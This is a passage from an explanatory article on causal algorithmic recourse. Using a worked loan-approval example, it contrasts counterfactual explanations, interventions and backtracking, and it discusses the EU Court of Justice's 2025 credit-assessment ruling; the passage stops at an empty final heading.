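# Causal algorithmic recourse: advice that accounts for the effects of changing a feature

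## Refused applicants, counterfactual explanations and causal models

Algorithmic recourse is the set of actions by which a person can reverse an unfavourable decision made by a predictive model. In the usual example, a bank uses a model to assess a loan application, and the refused applicant wants to know what to do before applying again. Similar questions come up in hiring, bail, insurance and medical treatment. Causal algorithmic recourse is the part of the field that accounts for the fact that changing one thing about a person's life usually changes others. For example, someone who gets a raise will probably save more. Advice that ignores these further changes can require more effort than necessary or fail altogether.

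### A refused loan

Most of these models are classifiers. A classifier takes a list of facts about a person, called features, and returns a label, here "grant" or "refuse". Many classifiers compute a score from the features and then compare it with a threshold. A trained classifier is a fixed function, so the same features always give the same label.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced an applicant simple enough to work through by hand. The applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender looks at these two features only, and grants the loan when

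> salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000

The applicant's score is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = $200,000, which is $25,000 short, so the lender refuses. (The original formula takes the sign of the score minus the threshold, which strictly leaves a score of exactly $225,000 undecided. The worked answer only makes sense if such a score earns approval.)

### Counterfactual explanations

If the lender used a two-term formula, it could explain its decision by giving the applicant the formula. Most real classifiers are much more complicated. Even a toy neural network that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained for illustration in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* had 941 weights, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their models secret. They proposed leaving the model closed and describing changes to the input instead. In their example, a lender turns down someone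 with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, a description of how the input would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise. Wachter and colleagues hoped it would help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change for next time.

A great many altered inputs would flip any given decision, so the method looks for the nearest one. Write x for the person's actual features, f for the model's score, y′ for the score they want, and d for a measure of distance between two sets of features. The nearest counterfactual is the x′ that minimises

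> λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the target score, and the second penalizes distance from the person's real features. The number λ sets how much the target matters relative to the distance. In practice, one solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target. Standard training software can do this if it keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the person's features, instead of adjusting the weights to fit the data as it does in training.

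The distance needs some care. Wachter and colleagues suggested

> d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely feature k varies across the data. A change of a given size therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. Summing absolute differences, as opposed to squares, also tends to produce answers that change only one or two features, and those are easier to explain to someone.

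They tried several distances on a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each student, they searched for changes to these inputs that would produce an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search mostly changed the grade averages, sometimes to impossible values (−1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another). With the distance above, it left the grade averages alone and gave sensible exam scores, but for two of the five students shown it also changed their race from black to white. That change is worthwhile as an explanation because it reveals that the network's prediction depends on race, but it is useless as advice.

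If only one feature changes, the loan applicant's two candidate counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 and a balance of $30,000. The change in balance is proportionally smaller, at 20% compared with 33% for salary.

Statements of this kind now have some standing in European law. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them understand and challenge the decision, and that handing over an algorithm would not be enough. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a change in their personal data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the ruling doesn't require the company to give advice.

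### From explanations to actions

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, took up the question of advice directly. They defined recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model, and they searched over actions instead of over altered inputs:

> minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here f is the classifier's decision, with +1 for approval, and a is a list of changes, one for each feature. The cost function represents how hard those changes are for a person who starts at x. A(x) is the set of changes open to that person, which the law school example lacked. For an immutable feature such as age, the only change in the set is zero. A person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and the number of credit cards has to remain a whole number.

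If the problem has a solution, that solution is the easiest action that flips the decision. If it has none, the model provably offers this person no recourse, and the lender will keep refusing them for as long as it uses that model and they have no action that would change the decision. A method that only searches for explanations can't prove this, because it may miss one that exists. Ustun and colleagues could prove it because they considered only linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the lender's rule does. This let them use an integer programming solver, which finds the provably best combination of discrete choices. In their experiments, the solver found an action or proved that none existed in under a tenth of a second.

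"Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" introduced the flipset, a list of changes that would each get a refused applicant approved. In one item of its made-up example, the applicant cuts current debt from $3,250 to $1,000. US lenders must already send anyone they deny credit a notice giving the principal reason, but these notices often contain nothing a person can act on. The paper suggested enclosing a flipset with the notice.

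For the loan applicant, this approach recommends adding $5,000 to the balance. That is reasonable for the problem as posed, but the expression x + a assumes that a feature keeps its old value wherever a has a zero, whatever the person does to the other features. This is known in the literature as the assumption of independently manipulable features.

Wachter and colleagues called the assumption naive and defended it on two grounds. A person who checks their records for mistakes can treat each mistake separately, and accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience. They allowed that a causal model might help experts, such as a doctor choosing a treatment that will move a patient out of a risk group. Both grounds are decent reasons when the aim is to explain a decision, but they are much weaker when it is to advise someone, because that person will act in a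 world where salary and savings depend on each other.

*A survey of algorithmic recourse*, by Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), expressed the difference as two questions an applicant might ask: "What profile would have led to receiving the loan?" and "What actions would have led me to develop this profile?" Answering the first requires knowing only how the classifier maps features to decisions, while answering the second also requires knowing how the features affect each other. The survey tabulated more than fifty technical papers published between 2014 and 2020, the vast majority of which addressed the first question. That same year, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argued for seeking the action requiring the least effort whose effects would flip the decision, rather than the nearest counterfactual.

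The distinction has since become standard. *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, a thesis from October 2026, uses it to introduce recourse, with the example of a homeowner who is refused a renovation loan. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes structural causal models as the field's standard way of representing causality.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations giving each feature as a function of its direct causes and its background factors, which are influences that nobody has recorded. For the loan applicant, Karimi and colleagues supposed that people saving for a home put aside 30% of their salary:

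> balance = 0.3 × salary + background factor

The background factor covers everything else that moves a particular person's balance up or down, such as an inheritance, an illness or unusual thrift. Nothing else in the model affects salary, so its equation simply sets it equal to its own background factor. The formal definition in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) adds a probability distribution that describes how the background factors vary across the population.

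These equations describe causation in only one direction. Depositing $3,000 would not bring about a $10,000 raise, even though the balance equation can be rearranged algebraically to give salary in terms of balance.

The lender chose its scoring rule and can know it exactly, but the balance equation is a claim about how people live, and it may be wrong.

A causal graph is a diagram that shows which features directly affect which others, without the equations. The applicant's graph has a single arrow, salary → balance. Salary is a parent, or direct cause, of balance. A feature's descendants are all the features reached by following arrows forward from it. If the model also included education, with an arrow to salary, then salary and balance would both be descendants of education, but education would be a parent of salary only. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018)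 points out that the graph holds less information than the equations. The arrow from salary to balance would look the same whether people saved 3% of their salary or saved nothing until they earned $60,000.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a feature X to a value x from outside the model, and any effects of X follow from that value. Formally, it replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a gas grill. Normally the height of the flame depends on the gas and the igniter. Someone could instead pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match. How the meat cooks would still depend on the flame, but the setting of the gas knob wouldn't change.

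The effects of an intervention travel only in the direction of the arrows. Setting the applicant's salary changes the balance, which is called a downstream change, but setting the balance does not change the salary. Correlation, by contrast, supports guesses in both directions. Someone who learns that a stranger has a large balance can reasonably guess that the stranger also has a good salary, and vice versa. This is why correlations alone are a poor basis for advice.

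Hidden confounding occurs when two or more features share an unobserved common cause. Suppose that wealthy parents help some applicants into well-paid jobs and also top up their savings, and that the lender has no record of the parents' wealth. Salary and balance will then rise together in the lender's data partly because of the parents' wealth, and not only because applicants save some of their salary. An analyst who estimates the savings rate from that data will get a figure above 30%, and will overstate how much a raise would increase an applicant's balance. Causal graphs mark hidden confounding with a double-headed arrow. Karimi and colleagues assumed there was none, so that the background factors for salary and balance are independent of each other.

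### Working out what a raise would do

Suppose the applicant is considering a raise to $85,000. We need to calculate a structural counterfactual, meaning the features this person would have after an intervention if their background factors stayed the same. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a procedure with three steps: abduction, action and prediction. He describes these as explaining the past, bending the course of history slightly, and predicting the future from there.

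**Abduction** uses what the lender knows about the applicant to calculate the background factor. A salary of $75,000 accounts for 0.3 × 75,000 = $22,500 of the balance. The actual balance is $25,000, so the background factor is the remaining $2,500.

**Action** replaces the equation for salary with salary = $85,000. The balance equation stays as it was.

The **prediction** step computes the new values from the equations, using the recovered background factor. The new balance is 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000. The new score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, which is exactly the threshold, so the lender grants the loan.

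A $10,000 raise closes a $25,000 gap because each extra dollar of salary adds $2.50 to the score. One dollar is added directly, and the other $1.50 comes from the balance, which rises by 30 cents and which the lender multiplies by five. No smaller raise would have been enough, whereas the counterfactual explanation had put the required salary at $100,000.

Abduction makes the answer specific to this person. In the population that Karimi and colleagues simulated, the background factor for balance averages zero. An applicant with that average and a salary of $85,000 would have a balance of $25,500 and a score of $212,500, and would be refused again. The refused applicant does better because they have somehow saved $2,500 more than average for their salary, and the calculation keeps that amount in their balance when their salary rises.

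A single subtraction recovered the background factor here because the equation adds it on. In Pearl's general version, the evidence may fit many values of the background factors, so abduction gives a probability for each instead of identifying a single value.

The calculation describes what would have happened if the applicant had been earning $85,000 all along. As Karimi and colleagues explain in their survey, using it as advice about the next application also assumes that the world stays the same in the meantime. For this applicant, the 30% savings habit has to continue, the extra $2,500 has to still be there, and the lender has to keep its rule.

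## What else changes when one feature changes

The statement "If your salary were $85,000, you would get the loan" specifies only salary, but the lender's rule also uses a balance. Whether the statement is true depends on which balance goes with the higher salary. There are at least four ways to choose that balance, and they don't all lead to the same decision for the loan applicant.

### Four readings of the same sentence

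The simplest reading holds everything else fixed. The balance stays at $25,000, the score is 85,000 + 5 × 25,000 = $210,000, and the lender refuses again. Wachter and colleagues read their counterfactual explanations this way, and the flipset uses the same assumption. The answer describes the lender's rule, since it is the score that rule gives to an application form with one entry changed.

A second approach, which statisticians call conditioning, is to look at typical people who earn $85,000. These are the average savers from the earlier calculation, with $25,500 in the bank and a score of $212,500, which again leads to a refusal. This approach uses what a salary of $85,000 indicates about a person but ignores this applicant's extra savings.

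Conditioning is common in feature attribution, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features. Many attribution methods use Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players. Calculating them requires deciding what the model would predict if only some of the features were known. Conditioning fills in the unknown features with values typical of similar people. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), Janzing and colleagues argued that this was a conceptual mistake and that attribution methods should use interventions instead. Chen and colleagues replied that neither choice is better in general. They called conditioning "true to the data" and intervening "true to the model", and used credit risk as one of two examples where the choice matters.

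Causal recourse uses the interventional reading, which gives the balance of $28,000 already worked out for the raise. The resulting score of $225,000 is just enough for the loan.

The last reading is backtracking, which explains the change by different earlier conditions, such as longer training or a better employer. Backtracking changes the background factors and keeps every equation, whereas an intervention replaces an equation and keeps the background factors. In the applicant's model, salary depends only on its own background factor, so backtracking raises that factor by $10,000. The closest such history has no other differences, so the balance is again $28,000. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) points out that backtracking and intervention agree whenever the changed feature has no causes among the other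 features.

Which reading of "If your salary were $85,000, you would get the loan" is correct depends on why the salary figure changes. Suppose the applicant already earns $85,000 and the lender typed in $75,000 by accident. Correcting the error leaves the recorded balance at $25,000, which was already right, so the score becomes $210,000 and the lender still refuses, making the statement false. If the applicant's salary instead rose to $85,000 through a raise, the statement would be true, because the lender would approve the loan once the extra savings had built up.

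### Starting from the balance

Backtracking and intervention differ when the feature has causes. For the counterfactual "if your balance were $30,000", holding everything else fixed gives 75,000 + 5 × 30,000 = $225,000, and the lender grants the loan. An intervention gives the same answer, because depositing $5,000 leaves the applicant's salary at $75,000.

Backtracking keeps the balance equation in force, so it requires

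> 30,000 = 0.3 × salary + background factor

and something on the right-hand side has to differ from the facts. If the background factor stays at $2,500, the salary must be 27,500 / 0.3, or about $91,667. The score is then about $241,667. If the salary stays at $75,000 instead, the background factor must be $7,500, and the score is $225,000. Any mixture of the two changes also works, provided it adds up.

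The typical salary of people with $30,000 in the bank depends on the average salary and on how widely salaries and background factors vary in the population, as well as on the savings rule.

| Reading | Balance if salary were $85,000 | Score | Salary if balance were $30,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the rest fixed | $25,000 | $210,000 | $75,000 | $225,000 |
| Typical people | $25,500 | $212,500 | depends on the population | depends on the population |
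| Intervene | $28,000 | $225,000 | $75,000 | $225,000 |
| Backtrack | $28,000 | $225,000 | $75,000 to about $91,667 | $225,000 to about $241,667 |

### Lewis's case against backtracking

Philosophers were arguing about backtracking long before anyone applied it to loans. Its best-known opponent is David Lewis, whose 1979 paper "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow" discusses a case in which two reasonable-sounding arguments reach opposite conclusions. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. The first argument is that if Jim asked Jack for a favour today, Jack would say no. The second is that Jim is too proud to ask for a favour after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would be glad to help.

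Lewis accepted that counterfactuals are vague enough to allow both readings. He thought that we normally reason in the first way, holding the past fixed until shortly before the supposed event, and backtrack only in special contexts. He also set backtracking aside because he wanted to define causation in terms of counterfactuals, so that, roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Backtracking would make it true that if the applicant had had a higher balance, they would have had a higher salary. The balance would then count as a cause of the salary, when in fact the salary is a cause of the balance.

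*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) describes the choice as a dilemma. In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the starting conditions fix everything that happens, so for an event to have gone differently, either something broke the laws or the starting conditions were different. Lewis chose to break the laws with a "small miracle" that brings about the supposed event and cuts it off from its usual causes. Pearl objected to the miracles but made the same choice. His interventions replace one equation, which has the same effect as the miracle in a form that people can calculate with.

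Several philosophers have since defended backtracking, and others think the two kinds of reasoning are appropriate in different situations. Psychologists have found that people use both. In a 2013 study by Gerstenberg and colleagues, participants were more likely to backtrack when explicitly asked about the causes of the supposed event. Most did not backtrack when asked about its effects. An applicant wondering how they ended up in their situation may therefore understand a lender's unexplained counterfactual differently from one wondering what to do now.

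### How backtracking works formally

Von Kügelgen and colleagues gave what they believe is the first general account of backtracking in structural causal models. In one of their examples, a court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. An intervention that stops the first rifleman from shooting leaves the order and the signal unchanged, so the second rifleman still shoots and the prisoner dies anyway. Backtracking keeps the rule that riflemen shoot exactly when the captain signals, so if the first rifleman hadn't shot, there would have been no signal and no court order, and the prisoner would be alive.

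Only one alternative history fits the supposition in that example. For the applicant's $30,000 balance there are infinitely many, so the method needs a way of choosing among them. This is the backtracking conditional, written P(u\* | u), which gives the probability of each alternative set of background factors u\* when the actual ones are u. A common choice is

> P(u\* | u) ∝ exp(−d(u\*, u))

where d is a distance, so that alternatives close to the facts are more probable. The calculation then has three steps. The analyst uses the person's actual features and the supposed ones together to update the probabilities of u and u\*, drops u, and runs the unchanged equations forward from u\*. The result is a range of possible features with a probability for each.

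Kladny and colleagues developed a practical version for models built from neural networks. In its simpler form it keeps only the most probable alternative, which means minimising

> Σᵢ dᵢ(uᵢ\*, uᵢ) subject to the supposed feature values holding

If distances are squared and a dollar of change counts equally in both background factors, a balance of $30,000 implies a salary of about $76,376 and a score of about $226,376 for the applicant. Most of the change is in the balance's own background factor, because raising the balance by a dollar through salary takes more than three dollars of salary. If salaries instead vary much more than savings habits, so that a $10,000 change in salary's background factor counts the same as a $1,000 change in the balance's, the implied salary is $90,000 and the score is $240,000.

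The backtracking answer depends heavily on the choice of distance, which the interventional answer doesn't require, and the lender can't determine the right distance from its data. Kladny and colleagues note that the analyst has to specify the backtracking conditional rather than learn it.

De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, make part of the choice explicit by having the analyst list which background factors may change, a list they call the scope. If the applicant's balance were $30,000, the salary would still be $75,000 with only the balance's background factor in the scope, but about $91,667 with only the salary's. A scope can also be too narrow to produce the supposed change. For example, changing only the balance's background factor could not give this applicant a salary of $85,000.

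Even without any restriction, backtracking can't handle some counterfactuals. Suppose the lender also recorded monthly pay, calculated as a twelfth of the annual salary. Backtracking can't handle "if your monthly pay had been higher and your annual salary the same", because no earlier conditions could have produced that combination. An intervention can always set the figures that way, even though the result would make no sense.

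### Advice and explanation

The case for intervention is strong when the purpose is advice. The sentence "if your balance had been $28,000, you would have got the loan" is true if one backtracks through salary alone, because this applicant would have had $28,000 if they had been earning $85,000. But if the applicant treats it as advice and saves another $3,000, their salary stays at $75,000. Their score will be 75,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $215,000, and the lender will refuse them.

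Typical people are also a poor guide to what one person should do. Someone with average savings for their income needs to earn $90,000 to get this loan, which is $5,000 more than the applicant needs. The error can go the other way too. A person who has saved $2,500 less than average would score only $212,500 on a salary of $90,000. (Averages become more useful when nobody knows the equations, which is the usual situation.)

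Von Kügelgen and colleagues advocate backtracking but still recommend interventions for recourse. They also prove a result that shows why backtracking can't replace interventions. If two features always have the same value, the first might cause the second, the second might cause the first, or a single background factor might set both. Backtracking gives the same answers in all three cases. But changing the first feature would change the second only if the first is the cause, so an adviser needs to know which case applies.

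Backtracking can still give wrong answers if the causal graph is wrong. Kladny and colleagues trained a second model with one arrow reversed and got different, incorrect answers. The reversal turned an effect of the feature being changed into one of its causes. The method therefore changed the mistaken cause's background factor to help produce the supposed value, when it should have left that factor unchanged.

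There is more disagreement about which reading suits the explanation of a past decision. Wachter and colleagues hold the other features fixed, and critics have objected to this for different reasons. Beckers argued that it departs from the interventional reading used in causal modelling. Mahajan and colleagues and Crupi and colleagues objected that it produces combinations of features that the causal laws rule out. Von Kügelgen and colleagues observe that the alternatives these last two groups proposed are a kind of backtracking. They suggest backtracking for people who want to understand, diagnose or contest a decision, and would explain a refusal by finding the features most likely to have accompanied an approval.

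For the loan applicant, again counting a dollar equally in both background factors, that explanation is a salary of $77,000 and a balance of $29,600. Of the extra $4,600 in the bank, $600 comes from the higher salary and $4,000 from the balance's background factor. The explanation describes slightly different circumstances in which the lender would have approved the loan. The savings are consistent with the salary, but the explanation doesn't tell the applicant how to reach those circumstances.

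An experiment by Kladny and colleagues shows the appeal of backtracking explanations. They used images of handwritten digits in which thickening the strokes makes them brighter. When they asked what a digit would have looked like with brighter strokes, backtracking also made the strokes thicker, and the result resembled other digits in the data. An intervention produced bright, thin strokes, which are rare in the data. They consider this a weakness of interventions for learning how the data came about, and that seems right. But it isn't a weakness in a forecast, because brightening the digit with photo-editing software would leave the strokes thin.

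The dispute about explanation seems smaller once we specify what needs explaining. If the applicant wants to know how the lender's rule treated their form, holding the other features fixed gives an exact answer. This requires no causal model, because the rule only adds two numbers and doesn't depend on people's saving habits. Backtracking is better if the applicant wants to know how they came to have a form that the rule rejects, since that is a question about their own history. Kladny and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining a model's prediction from explaining the real quantities behind it.

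The approaches are closely related mathematically. The method of Kladny and colleagues includes ordinary counterfactual explanations as the special case where all the features form a single block with no internal causal structure. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses a single objective with an adjustable weight λ. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary counterfactual explanations, and letting it grow without limit gives deep backtracking ones. The framework also recovers causal recourse, but only under a convexity assumption. De Aguas and Jullum identify conditions under which one can rewrite a backtracking explanation as an intervention. To count as recourse, the change must also be one that the person can make and that would work.

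### The proposal to say "contrastive"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "counterfactual", which covers both an explanation of a refusal and a calculation of what an action would have done. In their survey, Karimi and colleagues proposed calling ordinary counterfactual explanations "contrastive explanations" and calling recommended sets of actions, including their downstream changes, "consequential recommendations". They acknowledge that both are counterfactual.

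The term "contrastive" comes from research on how people explain things to each other. Someone who asks "why P?" usually means "why P rather than Q?", and a good answer depends on what Q is. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened a door because she was hot. Being hot explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because it would explain either action equally well. A refused applicant normally wants to know why they were refused rather than approved.

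The proposal has only partly caught on. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* adopts both names, but *Causal Machine Learning* uses "contrastive explanations" as the heading for both counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, which removes the distinction. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) objects that people treat "contrastive" and "counterfactual" as interchangeable when they aren't. A contrast is between two outcomes (refused rather than approved), whereas a counterfactual about causes is about what would follow if a cause were different.

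The new names help to separate explanations from advice, but they don't determine what happens to the other features, because "why was I refused rather than approved?" has one answer if the balance is held fixed and another under backtracking.

### The wording of the EU judgment

The same ambiguity appears in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice's judgment in the case of the customer refused a phone contract. The Court said that the Austrian court that had asked for guidance could find it sufficient to tell the customer how much "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the outcome. The judgment doesn't specify what should happen to the rest of the data when one item varies.

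The most natural reading is probably that the rest of the data stays fixed. The phrase refers to data that the system took into account, so only the input to the assessment varies, not the customer's actual circumstances. The purpose of the right supports this reading. According to the Court of Justice, people are entitled to this information mainly so that they can express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, and the judgment doesn't mention helping them qualify next time.

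The facts of the case also fit this reading. The credit assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had given the customer information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, but the profiling had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. To challenge this discrepancy, she needed to know how the system had used her data. A court-appointed expert said the data the company should disclose included her date of birth, address and sex. Learning that a different date of birth would have changed the result could help in a dispute, even though nobody can change their date of birth.

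Still, the wording doesn't settle the matter. "A variation in the personal data" could cover several items changing together, and a company could argue that realistic variations are more informative than impossible ones. The Court of Justice also wrote only that the Austrian court "could, inter alia" accept such information, which makes it one acceptable form of explanation among others. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment doesn't mention it, but requires a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied.

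## How advice fails when features are treated as independent

A lender that tells the applicant to earn $100,000 or to save another $5,000 assumes that changing one feature leaves the rest as they are. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) represents this assumption of independently manipulable features as a causal graph. Features can share causes, such as a person's sex or an unrecorded factor, but no arrow runs from one feature to another. This assumption is weaker than statistical independence, because two features with a common cause may be closely correlated even if a person could change either one without affecting the other.

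Counterfactual explanations still change features independently, as Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*. This is harmless for studying a classifier, but it causes problems when a person has to make the change in real life.

### Too much effort, too little, and effort nobody counted

Someone who treats a counterfactual explanation as instructions can follow it in two ways. They can change only the features it names and let the others change as a result, or they can also hold every other feature at its present value. Karimi and colleagues considered and rejected both approaches in an early workshop version of their paper.

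If changing one feature also changes others, the advice can require unnecessary effort. The loan applicant who raises their salary to $100,000 will have $32,500 in the bank and a score of $262,500, which is $37,500 more than the lender requires. A salary of $85,000 would have been enough.

Changing one feature can also affect others in ways that cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a team that wants a better yield from its rice paddy. A model predicts yield from features such as temperature, sunlight, water supply and seed quality, but the team's main choice is where to put the paddy. Suppose a counterfactual explanation recommends higher ground. Temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, so the colder air may cancel the gain from moving and leave the predicted yield unchanged.

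The team could avoid this by keeping the temperature constant, but it would need to invest heavily in a greenhouse. The usual cost functions assign zero cost to a feature that doesn't change, so they would leave out the expense of the greenhouse. Sometimes holding a feature fixed is impossible or silly. For the loan applicant, holding the balance at $25,000 on a salary of $100,000 would mean getting rid of the $7,500 they would otherwise have saved.

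For two features and a linear score, a short calculation shows whether the advice is too demanding or not demanding enough. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights that the classifier gives to the features, let the second feature rise by β for each unit of the first, and let g be the shortfall in the score. The change in the first feature that would close the gap is

> g / w₁ if the features are independently manipulable, and g / (w₁ + w₂β) if they are not

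For the loan applicant, these come to 25,000 / 1 = $25,000 and 25,000 / 2.5 = $10,000. The recommended change is larger than necessary because w₂β has the same sign as w₁. When the signs are opposite, the recommended change is too small, and if w₂β is also larger in magnitude than w₁, changing the first feature in the recommended direction moves the person further from the desired outcome.

### When spending rises with income

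Plečko and colleagues have an example with the unfavourable sign. A lender grants a cash loan when income minus expenditure is at least 1. Both quantities are on a scale where zero is the population average, and

> expenditure = α × income + background factor

so α is the amount by which a person's spending rises when their income rises by one unit. The applicant has an income of 1 and an expenditure of 0.5. The difference is 0.5, and the lender refuses.

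An analyst who treats the features as independently manipulable would tell the applicant to raise their income by 0.5, to 1.5. That is right if α is zero. If α is 0.5, the applicant's expenditure goes up to 0.75 as well, the difference is only 0.75, and the lender refuses again. In general, an income rise of δ increases the difference by δ − αδ, so the applicant needs

> 0.5 + δ(1 − α) ≥ 1, which gives δ ≥ 1 / (2(1 − α)) when α < 1

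At α = 0.5 the smallest sufficient rise is 1, which takes income to 2 and expenditure to 1. (The published version of the constraint subtracts αδ from expenditure where it should add it, but the solution printed below it is correct.)

| α | Difference after the recommended rise of 0.5 | Rise actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | no rise works |
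| 1.5 | 0.25 | no rise works |

As α increases, the raise needed grows slowly at first and then very quickly. Someone who spends 90% of each extra unit they earn needs ten times the recommended raise, and someone who spends all of it can't get this loan by earning more. If α is above 1, each raise moves the person further from approval. In theory, they could qualify by taking a pay cut, but that would not be sensible advice.

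Two applicants with an income of 1 and an expenditure of 0.5 look identical on the application form and are the same distance from approval, but one may live where rents rise with wages and need a raise twice as large. For this reason, von Kügelgen and colleagues objected to a fairness measure that Gupta and colleagues had proposed in 2019. The measure compares groups by their average distance from the decision boundary, so it can miss differences in how hard people have to work to get approved.

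### When the advice is sure to work

Suppose a person changes exactly the features a counterfactual explanation names, by exactly the amounts it gives. Karimi and colleagues show in Proposition 3.1 that the person will in general end up with the feature values the explanation describes, and so be certain of the favourable decision, if and only if the changed features have no descendants.

The proof sorts the features into those the person changes, the descendants of those features, and everything else. The changed features take the values the person sets, and the features in the last group keep their old values because none of their causes has changed. If there are no descendants, the person's new features are therefore identical to the ones in the explanation, which the classifier is known to approve. If there is a descendant, its value generally changes too, because its causes have changed.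 The person's new features then differ from the ones in the explanation, and the classifier is no longer guaranteed to approve them.

The proof covers only descendants that the person isn't also setting directly. An explanation that names both a salary and a balance therefore avoids this failure, provided the applicant can bring both to the stated values.

Changing a feature doesn't always change its causal descendants. For example, if people saved nothing until they earned $60,000, a raise from $40,000 to $50,000 would not change someone's balance, even though balance is a descendant of salary. Karimi and colleagues treat such cases as rare and set them aside.

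This result identifies when advice is guaranteed to work, but advice without the guarantee often works too. The loan applicant's salary has a descendant, so the proposition doesn't guarantee that a raise to $100,000 will work, yet it succeeds by a wide margin because the extra savings help. The advice to deposit $5,000 is guaranteed to work, since the balance doesn't affect the lender's other feature. The applicant who was told to raise their income by 0.5 also had no guarantee, and the downstream change was harmful. Without knowing how the features affect each other, an adviser can't tell whether advice that lacks the guarantee will work.

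The advice therefore always works if no feature affects any other, but Karimi and colleagues think this is unrealistic for almost any set of features a lender would use. One could instead recommend changes only to features that don't affect any others, but then the loan applicant would never hear that a better-paid job is an option.

### Getting a raise or changing jobs

In the examples so far, changing one feature has changed another. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out that people change features indirectly, through their actions, and that a single action may change several features at once, before any of them affects another.

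In their example, a lender considers income and length of employment, and would approve an applicant who earned $5,000 more or had been in their job six months longer. The applicant could get the $5,000 by moving to a better-paid job, but that would reset their length of employment, and the lender might refuse them again. If they stayed and waited for a raise instead, their length of employment would grow in the meantime, so a smaller raise would be enough.

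Suppose the lender always counts six months in a job as equal to $5,000 of income, and the applicant has been in their present job for two years. If they move, they lose those 24 months and need another $20,000 of income to make up for it, on top of the original $5,000, so the new job would have to pay $25,000 more. If they stay and get a raise after three months, $2,500 is enough. If earning the full $5,000 raise would take six months of gruelling work, that work is unnecessary, since they will qualify by then just by staying.

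Adding an arrow from income to length of employment wouldn't fix this, because the arrow would have to represent a negative effect for a new job and a positive one for a raise. The adviser needs to know which action the person has in mind, and "increase your income" doesn't specify it.

The applicant may not know that some changes should be avoided, because counterfactual explanations usually mention only a few features. Someone told to earn more and owe less, but told nothing about length of employment, might reasonably change careers to do so. US credit notices can be even vaguer. Under the official interpretation of the rules, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short.

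Barocas and colleagues list four assumptions behind explanations of this kind. The first, just described, is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world.

The second assumption is that the data alone can put different features on a common scale, as Wachter and colleagues' distance measure does. One lender's records might equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income and a competitor's with $10,000, so the two lenders could give the same person different explanations. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for that person.

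They also question the assumption that a decision can be explained without regard to the rest of someone's life. If someone is about to change jobs for better health insurance, advice to stay longer in their current job might get them the loan but make them miss out on the insurance. Conversely, higher pay is useful for many things besides credit, so it may be the best choice even when another change would satisfy the lender more easily.

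The last assumption is that the model is stable, gives only yes-or-no answers, and is monotonic, meaning that moving further in the recommended direction never hurts. But lenders routinely retrain their models, and many also set an interest rate rather than just approving or rejecting applicants. An applicant who learns how to get an expensive loan may be no closer to knowing how to get a cheap one. Monotonicity matters a great deal for downstream changes. A model might learn to favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more. An applicant aiming for that range could then overshoot it, or a downstream change that looked helpful could push them past it.

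More information about the applicant would help with several of these problems, but to know which changes are realistic, a lender would have to learn about people's health, families and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender has to intrude on people's lives to give them advice that respects their choices. Giving people several explanations to choose from is less intrusive, but a customer who received enough of them could reconstruct the model that the lender wanted to keep secret.

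### Making the end point plausible

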